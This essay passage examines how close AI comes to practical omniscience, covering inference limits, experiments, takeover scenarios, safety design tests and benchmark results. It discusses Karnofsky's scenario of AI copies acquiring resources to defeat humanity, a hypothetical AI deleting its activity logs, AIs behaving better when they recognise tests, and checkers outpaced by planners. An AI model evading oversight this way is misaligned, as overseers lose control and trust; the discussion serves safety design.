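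A second LessWrong post, *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, gives a simpler example of the limit. Someone tells you that he has three siblings, and that the first is male and the second is female. No intelligence, however great, can work out the sex of the third from this. The post calls everything that follows from some data their "maximum inference". It adds that reaching an answer within this maximum can still take an impractical amount of computing. Its example is finding the shortest route through a list of cities, which supposedly takes longer than the lifetime of the universe for a couple of hundred cities.

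The siblings are a good example, but the cities aren't. Trying every route would indeed take that long, but specialists have used better methods to find routes through tens of thousands of cities and prove that they are the shortest. Gwern had this sort of case in mind when he warned against inferring too much from worst-case difficulty. The post is more convincing when it argues that no system could be superintelligent and yet start with no knowledge, since whatever makes it good at learning is already a kind of knowledge. But this also means that the limits on starting from nothing matter little for an AI that has read the physics textbooks.

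Even Yudkowsky's brilliant humans don't rely on the video alone. They eventually persuade the aliens to let them use the alien internet, where they read physics papers and learn from the aliens' experiments. They then send instructions to alien laboratories and trick somebody into mixing the contents of some vials. This takes three alien days, during which the humans have half a billion years to think. The story is a strong argument that fast and clever thinkers can do a great deal with very little data. But it isn't an example of getting answers from thought alone, because the humans keep finding ways to get more data.

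### Thinking and experiments

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017), a founding editor of *Wired*, rejects what he calls "thinkism", the view that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that no intelligence could work out how the human body functions just by reading and thinking about the existing literature. Cells grow at their own pace, so experiments on them take days, months or years. Even physicists a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

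Kelly doesn't think simulations can remove the need to wait. A simulation can run faster than the thing it simulates only by leaving something out, and researchers have to check it against reality, which also takes time. This is true, but what the simulation leaves out may not matter to the person asking. Astronomers can calculate eclipses centuries ahead in a moment while leaving out nearly everything about the Sun, the Earth and the Moon.

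He also underestimates how much reading can reveal. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist, noticed that one group of medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, while another reported that patients with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers turn white and painful in the cold, often have unusually viscous blood. The two groups of papers rarely cited each other. Swanson suggested that fish oil might help these patients, and a small trial published in 1989 found that it helped some of them. Anybody who combined the two literatures could have formed this hypothesis. Nobody knows how many more like it remain to be found, but it took a trial to test this one.

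So intelligence can't replace experiments in general, but it can reduce the number that people need. Thomas Edison is said to have tested 1,600 materials for his light bulb's filament. If exactly one had been suitable and each had been equally likely, finding it would have required about 10.6 bits of information. Testing one material would at first have provided less than a hundredth of a bit on average. Someone with a theory of which materials melt or burn too easily could have ruled out hundreds without testing them. A yes-or-no test can't provide more than one bit on average, but a smarter experimenter can choose tests that come much closer to that limit than Edison's did.

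Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, an essay from late 2023, uses Edison as an example to argue that most of the work of invention is trial and error. Its author asked Bostrom about this, and Bostrom replied that a smarter designer could look for designs that don't depend on exact measurements. Lego bricks, for example, click into place without anyone measuring them. This is a reasonable point about designing machines, where we can choose among many solutions. It helps less with a question like what causes Alzheimer's disease, because we have to explain the brain as it is.

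The same essay predicts that AI will level off at around human performance on many tasks when it reaches the frontier of human knowledge. It argues that a physics student who has read 20 textbooks won't become superhuman by reading 180 more. This seems right about textbooks, but AlphaZero became stronger than any human at chess by playing against itself, which worked because the rules determine who wins. In chess and mathematics, a system can check whether it is right without making any observations, so human knowledge doesn't limit how good it can get.

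In October 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay on how much good powerful AI could do. He borrows from economics the idea of marginal returns. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots, and we can likewise ask how much more intelligence would help with a given task when other things are scarce. He lists five factors that can limit the returns:

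- the speed of the outside world, including cells, animals and machinery;
- the need for data;
- the intrinsic complexity of some systems, such as chaotic ones;
- constraints from people, including laws and habits;
- the laws of physics.

Amodei's example of limited data is much the same as Kelly's. Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and he doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better until they had a bigger accelerator. If he is right, Altman's year for solving high-energy physics would have to come after several years of construction.

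The effect of waiting on the pace of research is easy to calculate. Suppose thinking takes up a share s of the time needed to develop a drug, and AI makes the thinking k times faster. The whole process then becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-s)+s/k}$$

In computer science, Amdahl's law describes how the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit the overall gain. If a drug takes ten years to develop, three of thinking and seven of laboratory work and trials, then even infinitely fast thinking leaves seven years, which makes the process only about 1.4 times as fast.

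Amodei nevertheless predicts that AI could achieve 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in biology within five to ten years, about ten times the usual rate. This is consistent with the other limits because he expects AI to work around them over time. It could choose better candidates for trials, most of which now fail, and invent faster ways of measuring whether a treatment works. He also thinks many discoveries could have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, for about 25 years before anyone turned it into a gene-editing tool.

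These are good reasons to expect more than a factor of 1.4. But how much of the seven years of waiting AI can remove is a matter of judgement, and it depends on the treatment. A trial of an antibiotic can give results within weeks. To find out whether a pill taken at 50 helps people reach 100, researchers must either wait 50 years or find something they can measure sooner that reliably predicts survival. They would also need to check that prediction, though old medical records might help.

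Kelly and Amodei disagree less than their titles suggest. Kelly expects AI to accelerate discovery significantly and denies only that it will do so instantly. Amodei also rejects the idea that a superintelligence would transform the world in seconds or days. In January 2026, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power". This is compatible with his list of limits, because a tenfold acceleration of science would give people enormous power and still leave many of their questions unanswered.

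### Danger without omniscience

These limits are less reassuring if AI can be dangerous without godlike powers, as Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argues. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), he sets aside superintelligence and supposes that AI systems are only about as capable as humans. Training such a system takes vastly more computing than running it, so he estimates that whoever trained the first one could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for a year.

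A number like that could arise if training takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and one copy needs 10¹⁴ a second to think at human speed. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so a copy uses about 3 × 10²¹ operations in a year. The operations used in training could therefore run roughly 300 million copies for a year, which is about the population of the United States.

Karnofsky argues that if the copies worked together against humanity, they could earn money, acquire more computers, recruit human allies and eventually build up enough resources to win a conflict. This plan depends on a limited set of answers. It doesn't require the copies to predict the weather three months ahead, prove theorems nobody else can prove, or know what anyone is about to do. Whether AI systems would want to do this is a separate question, which he discusses elsewhere.

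Understanding AI responds to such arguments by arguing that important knowledge is scattered among the heads and private files of millions of people. The essay takes this point from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who used it in 1945 against central planning. Rocket companies and defence contractors, for example, are unlikely to share their knowledge of rockets and weapons with a hostile AI, so power would stay spread out, as it is today.

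Hayek's point is a serious objection to the premise that an AI's data would settle people's questions, since nobody has put all those data in one place. It is a weaker reason to expect safety, because a company that uses an AI system to design rockets has to give it knowledge the company would hide from a rival. If copies of one system worked for thousands of companies, together they could learn much of what Hayek thought no planner could learn.

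One weakness of Karnofsky's comparison with a human population is that copies of one system would start out with the same knowledge and blind spots, whereas three hundred million people know different things because they have led different lives. The copies could divide up the work and learn different things from it, but at first they would together know no more than one of them. They would also depend on people to supply electricity and repair machines, perhaps for years.

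Kelly, too, now thinks that fifty years from now there are more likely to be countless interacting AIs, from very dim to brilliant, than one huge AI in the sky (*Swarm Intelligence*, 2026). In *New Units of Knowledge*, published a few weeks later, he writes that no AI will ever be as smart as all AIs together. This makes a single omniscient machine less likely. But a patient who gets the right diagnosis doesn't mind whether it came from one machine or a thousand, and Kelly accepts that the swarm could have powers none of its members has. He also expects that nobody will control the swarm and thinks it might suddenly collapse, so it could do a lot of harm without any of its members knowing very much.

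### A test that supposes omniscience

Limits on what an AI can deduce don't guarantee safety, because the AI may learn the same facts in other ways. Suppose a company's AI would delete its activity logs if it had the administrator's password. The password is long and random, so no amount of reasoning could reveal it, but the AI would still delete the logs if somebody pasted the password into an email it could read.

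Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, last edited in 2016 by Yudkowsky and others, describes a way to catch designs like this. Designers imagine that their system suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome it chose. If it would then do something catastrophic, they should treat this as a bug, even if they are confident the system will never have such powers. The company's AI fails this test because only ignorance stops it from deleting the logs.

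This is a standard for designers, not a forecast that any AI will be omniscient. Arbital compares it to finding that a rocket's program would make the engines explode if four planets lined up. NASA's engineers would fix the program even if the next alignment were a century away, because a correct program wouldn't blow up the rocket under any alignment of the planets.

The article gives several examples of what passing would involve. A programmer with a pause button can stop an AI only if its powers grow slowly enough for her to react. A better design would have the AI detect that it had gained a new capability and pause itself until somebody approved its use. A list of forbidden plans is also risky, because an AI with new options may find a harmful plan that isn't on the list. An AI allowed to use only approved kinds of plan would leave the new options alone. The designers should also ensure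 the AI never searches for a way round their security, even if they expect the search to fail.

Estimates of what an AI can't do are still useful as a second line of defence. Designers might build an AI that doesn't want to contact the outside world without permission and also put it inside a metal cage that blocks radio signals, but they shouldn't rely on the cage alone.

Nobody can carry out the test literally, because there is no way to give a system every fact. If Wolpert is right, no device inside the universe could have guaranteed answers to every question about it. Designers can still check at each step of a design whether safety depends on the system not knowing something. They can also give the system particular facts and see what it does. For example, the company could give its AI a password to some dummy logs, though an AI that recognised the logs as dummies might behave better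 than usual.

Passing wouldn't be enough to make a system safe. A robot surgeon that would operate perfectly if it knew everything might still kill a patient because it didn't know about her allergy. It is also hard to say when a system has gained a new capability. An adviser that learns a little from every conversation could be pausing all day, and a hospital might well prefer a rival that didn't.

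A commenter on the article asks whether an AI made of many subsystems has to stay safe even if one of them becomes omniscient and the others don't. One reply calls the commenter "Paul", so this is very probably Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who often took part in discussions on Arbital. He thinks such a guarantee would be nice but ambitious. He doesn't expect large gaps in power between subsystems to open up unnoticed in normal operation, and he thinks designers can say fairly precisely how large a gap would be safe.

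His case shows why imagining complete omniscience isn't enough. Suppose one part of an AI proposes plans and another part rejects the dangerous ones. If both knew everything, the checker would catch every dangerous plan. If only the planner knew everything, it might propose a plan whose dangers the checker couldn't recognise. The system could therefore be safe when both parts are ignorant or both are omniscient, but not in between.

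Another commenter replies that designers should make the AI detect when one subsystem gets too far ahead of another, and then limit that subsystem or shut down. A further reply points out that Paul had called the scenario unlikely, and hadn't said that it would be safe. A design that would be unsafe in this scenario fails the test even if the scenario is unlikely. But designers have limited time, so it is reasonable for them to begin with the failures they think most probable.

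The gap may also be hard to detect, because a checker that has fallen behind can't follow the planner's best ideas and so can't easily tell how far ahead the planner is. The designers could instead regularly test the planner on hard problems whose answers they already know. This would work only as long as the problems were hard enough to measure the planner's ability and the planner was trying to solve them.

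## How close present AI systems come

Researchers already test AI systems on thousands of questions with known answers. Several tests measure parts of practical omniscience, but none measures it directly, because nobody has a list of all the questions people care about. Scores have risen so fast that most figures from 2025 are a poor guide to current systems.

### Recalling facts

In November 2025 Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, released a test of factual knowledge with the ambitious name AA-Omniscience. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its 6,000 questions, which cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. One question is how much heat a short ton of coal coke gives off when it burns, in millions of British thermal units to one decimal place. (The answer is 24.8.)

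A program built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed any that were ambiguous or too easy for leading models. The models must answer from memory, without searching the web. The testers tell them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

If a model gives c correct answers, p partly correct ones and i incorrect ones, and abstains a times, its score is

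$$100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

A wrong answer therefore subtracts as many points as a right one adds. This penalty suits a user who wants an answer whenever the model is more than 50% sure. A model that refused every question would score 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models in the first round. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus had the best score, 4.8.

The best score on the original questions had risen to 43 by August 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. In October the company released a new version without the questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. The new version has 3,000 questions, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads on *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a score of 54.

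The table breaks down the scores of two models from each version. We calculated some entries from the published figures, so they are approximate.

| Model | Version | Right | Wrong | Partly right or no answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | First | 39% | 49% | 12% | −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | First | 36% | 31% | 33% | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 |

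Fable 5.1 knows more than Gemini 4 Carbon but gives more than four times as many wrong answers. A doctor who wants an answer only when the system is at least 90% sure should deduct 9 points for each mistake. With that penalty, Carbon would score about 18 and Fable 5.1 about −130, which is worse than the 0 a system would get for never answering. This is a little unfair to Fable 5.1, which might have abstained more often if the testers had told it to answer only when it was at least 90% sure.

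A model that knows more facts isn't always better at recognising what it doesn't know. In July 2026 The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported that Opus 5 scored 7 points higher on this test than its predecessor, but that its hallucination rate had risen by 14 points to 50%. Of the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, this rate is the share it gets wrong, as opposed to answering partly correctly or abstaining. A low rate doesn't show that a model knows much. In August the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that is very unlikely to have achieved it through broad knowledge.

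The test is also little help in choosing a system for a particular buyer. In the first round, Claude 4.1 Opus was the most reliable on law, GPT-5.1 on business and xAI's Grok 4 on health. Jackson and colleagues chose fields that account for 44% of US wages, but every question has the same weight, so a drug error that could kill someone lowers a model's score no more than any other error. The questions are all in English, and many of the sources come from English-speaking countries.

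### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues trace wrong answers to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to imitate a huge amount of text. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so the model can only memorise them. If 20% of the birthdays appear just once in the text, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage.

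Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know". But most tests don't penalise wrong answers, so developers who want good scores have a reason to prefer a model that guesses, even when it has only a 1 in 365 chance of being right, as with a stranger's birthday.

In an example OpenAI published with the paper, its model o4-mini got 24% of the questions on a short factual test right and 75% wrong. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. A ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it made nearly three times as many mistakes.

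AA-Omniscience removes this incentive by penalising mistakes, but only for developers who care more about this test than about the others. Even Artificial Analysis gives accuracy twice the weight of the hallucination rate in its overall index.

A person who wanted to know about coke would probably let the system search the web, which reduces errors but still leaves many. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes HalluHard, a test with 950 initial questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, each followed by two more. The best system, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, gave false information in about 30% of cases, compared with about 60% without search.

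On the research questions, searching reduced its error rate on whether a source existed from 38.6% to 7%. But in 29.5% of cases it still made claims that the source didn't support. Newer models may do much better, but the result shows that a system can find the right document and then misreport it, and a reader who checks only that the document exists won't notice.

### Hard questions with known answers

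The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and colleagues (2026) describe Humanity's Last Exam in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. They put together this set of 2,500 questions at the frontier of academic knowledge because models were already scoring above 90% on older tests. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed. According to the University of Sydney (2026), the organisers tried every question on leading AI models and rejected any that a model could answer.

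The first scores, in early 2025, were therefore low, at below 10%. By June 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 53.3%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*. In September, Wikipedia listed a best score of 61.4% on the questions without images.

Some of the remaining errors may be in the answer key. In 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science, estimated that published evidence contradicted about 29% of the exam's answers on chemistry and biology. Artificial Analysis now uses a refined set of 1,000 questions.

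Progress in mathematics has been even faster. FrontierMath, a test by the research group Epoch AI, consists of difficult problems whose answers a computer can check. Its hardest level, Tier 4, contains research problems that can take specialists weeks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on Tier 4 in early 2026. By June, The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reported 88% for Fable 5, on a corrected version of the set. In September the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%. Epoch AI had corrected the set because 42% of all FrontierMath problems contained errors, which suggests that exams at this level are hard to write.

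These percentages are not estimates of coverage, the weighted share of people's questions that a system can answer. The organisers selected questions that were hard for AI, which makes the scores lower than they would be on a typical list. But they also needed questions with known answers, which probably makes the scores higher than they would be on the questions that trouble people most, such as how to cure a disease that is currently incurable.

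Scores can also depend on the software around a model. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar puzzles, with specialised software that rival developers can't use. With the standard software, it scored 62.7%. A hospital should therefore test the whole system that its doctors will use, including its search tools and instructions, rather than rely on the model's best published score.

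### Questions nobody had answered

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with an internal version of Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for numbers s greater than 1 is the sum

$$\zeta(s)=1+\frac{1}{2^s}+\frac{1}{3^s}+\frac{1}{4^s}+\cdots$$

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers. The hypothesis is that it equals zero only at the negative even integers and at numbers whose real part is exactly 1/2. If true, this limits how unevenly the prime numbers can be spread. For example, nobody has counted the primes below 10⁴⁰, but if the hypothesis is true, a standard formula gives their number to about 17 significant figures.

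The next day, two organisations that support the proof-checking language Lean certified the proof as correct, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge says he steered the work towards a promising approach, and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

A deductively omniscient mathematician would already have known that the Riemann hypothesis was true, because it follows from axioms that mathematicians already accepted. Ordinary mathematicians were fairly confident of it too, since computers had checked more than 12 trillion zeros and found that all of them fit the hypothesis. The proof made them certain, and it also established many theorems that they had proved only by assuming the hypothesis. But the proof has no immediate practical applications, as International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician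 Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* points out.

This is an astonishing achievement, but we can't infer a success rate from one success. Epoch AI's test on open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős is more useful for that. In September 2026, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra attempted 68 of them with a fixed budget and solved two, or about 3%. In the same month, Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4. Both tests involve research mathematics, but somebody had already solved the Tier 4 problems, while everyone who had tried the Erdős problems had failed. Alpöge had a newer model and worked with it for months, so the 3% doesn't measure what an expert can achieve with a large budget.

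In October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many include Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that those without them could contain errors. To calculate a success rate, we would need to know how many problems the model attempted and how many of the unchecked proofs are right.

It can also be hard to tell whether a question was really open. In November 2025, as Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* (2025) recounts, OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had helped to solve ten Erdős problems. In fact, GPT-5 had found existing solutions on the internet that had gone unnoticed. Ten days later the company Harmonic announced that its system Aristotle had solved Erdős problem 124 in six hours. Aristotle's proof was correct, but it solved a version of the problem without an important condition, which Erdős had left out of two of the three papers in which he discussed the problem. The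 mathematician Terence Tao showed that this version follows from a known result.

A similar dispute followed Anthropic's announcement in September 2026 that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. *The New York Times* reported that a group in Copenhagen had been studying the system for four years and said it had shared its findings with Claude. If it did, some of the credit belongs to the group, and the discovery is weaker evidence of what Claude can find without such help.

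For someone who only wants the answer, it doesn't matter whether the system worked it out or found it in a forgotten paper. A mathematician who needed one of GPT-5's ten solutions benefited when GPT-5 found it. But the difference matters a great deal for predicting how the system will do on a question that nobody has answered, since there may be no paper to find.

thezvi, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, relays a further claim, that Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. Physicists can check the derivations on paper, but whether nature behaves as the theories predict is a separate question that may need an experiment.

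### Forecasts

A forecasting test can use questions that nobody can answer yet, so a model can't have seen the answers during training. The tester collects the forecasts and scores them once the outcomes are known.

The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the mean squared error that we used for rain forecasts. If $f_k$ is the probability a forecaster gives to event k, and $o_k$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score over N questions is

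$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}(f_k-o_k)^2$$

Lower is better. A forecaster who always gives 50% scores 0.25.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test that takes its questions from prediction markets and from regularly updated data on subjects such as economics and armed conflict. Lower scores are better. In October 2025 the institute reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and 0.101 for the best AI model, GPT-4.5. A forecaster who always gave a 72% probability to the outcome that happened would score about the same as the superforecasters, and one who always gave it 68% would score about the same as GPT-4.5.

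The superforecasters had answered only one round of questions, in 2024, so the comparison depends on an adjustment for each question's difficulty. The institute extrapolated the trend and estimated that models would match the superforecasters in about November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. GPT-4.5 is now old, so today's best systems are probably closer to the superforecasters than it was, and may have overtaken them.

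In the summer of 2025, an AI system that the British company Mantic built for forecasting came eighth in an open contest on the website Metaculus, ahead of hundreds of people.

A system that matched superforecasters would be very useful, but it would still be far from knowing the future. Superforecasters have been wrong about many events, and some uncertainty would remain however well anyone reasoned. The tests also favour questions that a tester can settle fairly soon and without argument, such as "Will unemployment be above 5% in March?" A question like "Will this reform make people's lives better?" is closer to what a voter wants to know, but it doesn't suit such a test.

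### What averages hide

In November 2026 Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, a test of easy questions such as school arithmetic and simple logic puzzles. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, explains that each model answers each question many times. If one correct answer per question is enough, the twelve best models all score between 99.3% and 100%, but if every answer has to be correct, the best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scores just over 92%.

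Even on easy questions, the best model gives at least one wrong answer to about one in thirteen when asked repeatedly. This is less alarming than it sounds, because one mistake is enough to fail a question. A model that answers a question correctly 99% of the time has about a 10% chance of at least one mistake in ten attempts, and a 63% chance in a hundred.

The gap is larger on harder work. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 50 of the 80 questions (62.5%) in a test on real spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). A model with a 91% chance of answering each question correctly on each attempt would get about the same result. An accountant might think such a model excellent after using it once, but would regularly find mistakes if they relied on it every day.

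Some of these mistakes are easy to reduce. If a model is right 91% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority answer from five attempts will be right more than 99% of the time. But this doesn't help if the model makes the same mistake every time. The accountant can't tell from five identical answers whether the model is reliable or has misread the spreadsheet.

Rare errors are harder to detect. Suppose a system gives one fatally wrong answer in every 10,000. A test with 3,000 questions has about a 74% chance of catching no such answers, even if its questions are just like the ones doctors ask. A hospital whose doctors ask 500 questions a day would get a fatally wrong answer about every 20 days.

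A test can instead be scored so that good work doesn't make up for a serious mistake. Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, gives no credit for an assignment that contains a material factual error, such as an invented court case. This is closer to how a judge would treat the work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims that GPT-6.2 Astra passes more than twice as often as Claude Fable 5.2. But the test has only 120 assignments, too few to detect an error that occurs once in 10,000.

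Forecasting scores also conceal errors about rare disasters, because the penalty for underestimating a small probability is tiny. Suppose the chance of a severe flood next year is 3%, and a model estimates it at 0.1%. On average, this error raises the model's Brier score on that question by (0.03 − 0.001)², or less than 0.001. The model could make the same error about every flood and stay near the top of the rankings, but an insurer who relied on its estimates would charge a thirtieth of what the cover was worth.

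### Answers people can check

Alpöge's proof has 17 million lines, so a person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to read it. Nobody had to, because he wrote it in Lean, which accepts a proof only if each step follows by fixed rules from definitions, axioms and earlier steps. Leonardo de Moura developed the first version of Lean at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that computer code is correct, according to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science.

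A Lean check still leaves some things for people to examine. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* lists three:

- the proof may rely on extra axioms, which amounts to assuming part of what it should prove;
- it may contain a gap, since Lean lets its users mark a missing proof with the word "sorry" and carry on;
- the statement in Lean may differ from the one that people care about.

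Aristotle's solution to problem 124 shows why the last of these matters. Lean checks such a proof correctly, but only against the statement that somebody typed in.

The Riemann hypothesis was a particularly good case because people had already written it down in Lean for other reasons. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes a project that added a formal statement of the hypothesis to Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, more than a year before anybody had a proof. People checking the proof therefore needed to understand only a short statement and the definitions it uses, not the 17 million lines. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved the statement in Mathlib, and separate programs then checked the proof. Two of these programs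 have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof.

Mathematicians increasingly treat a computer check of the proof, in a language such as Lean, as part of establishing a result. When Tristan Buckmaster announced progress on the equations of fluid flow in September 2026, he held back one result because its Lean check hadn't finished. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, requires publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years.

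James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, said that no human yet fully understands the proof. People can therefore know that the hypothesis is true without knowing why. They can use it to estimate the number of primes below 10⁴⁰, but they still don't understand why primes behave as they do.

Many answers outside mathematics are also easier to check than to find. People can check a program by running it and a stolen password by trying to log in with it. A new drug takes longer to check, but a trial can show whether it works before most of the people who might need it fall ill.

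A long-range policy forecast is much harder to check. Suppose a government is considering raising the pension age, and an adviser says there is a 70% chance that the change would increase employment among people in their sixties by 2050. The government has to decide this year, before it can find out whether employment will rise, and even in 2050 it won't be able to observe what would have happened without the change.

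Even if the government could observe both, one outcome would tell it very little about the adviser. Suppose the adviser had said 70% and a rival had said 50%. If the change did raise employment, this would favour the first adviser by a factor of 0.7/0.5, or about half a bit of evidence. The government would need about 84 such forecasts on average to gather ten bits, even if the first adviser's probabilities were exactly right.

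The government can check the adviser's record on shorter forecasts, which is useful because an adviser who is often wrong about next year is unlikely to be right about 2050. But an adviser can be excellent at forecasting next year and no better than anyone else at forecasting 2050, just as a weather model can be accurate for tomorrow and useless for a day three months away. The government can also examine the adviser's reasoning, but officials may not be able to find the mistakes if the adviser is much cleverer than they are.

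An adviser can meet our definition of practical omniscience even if nobody can tell that its answers are good. It might have excellent reasons for its 70% estimate, while the minister has no better reason to believe it than the stranger had to believe the man with the broken compass.
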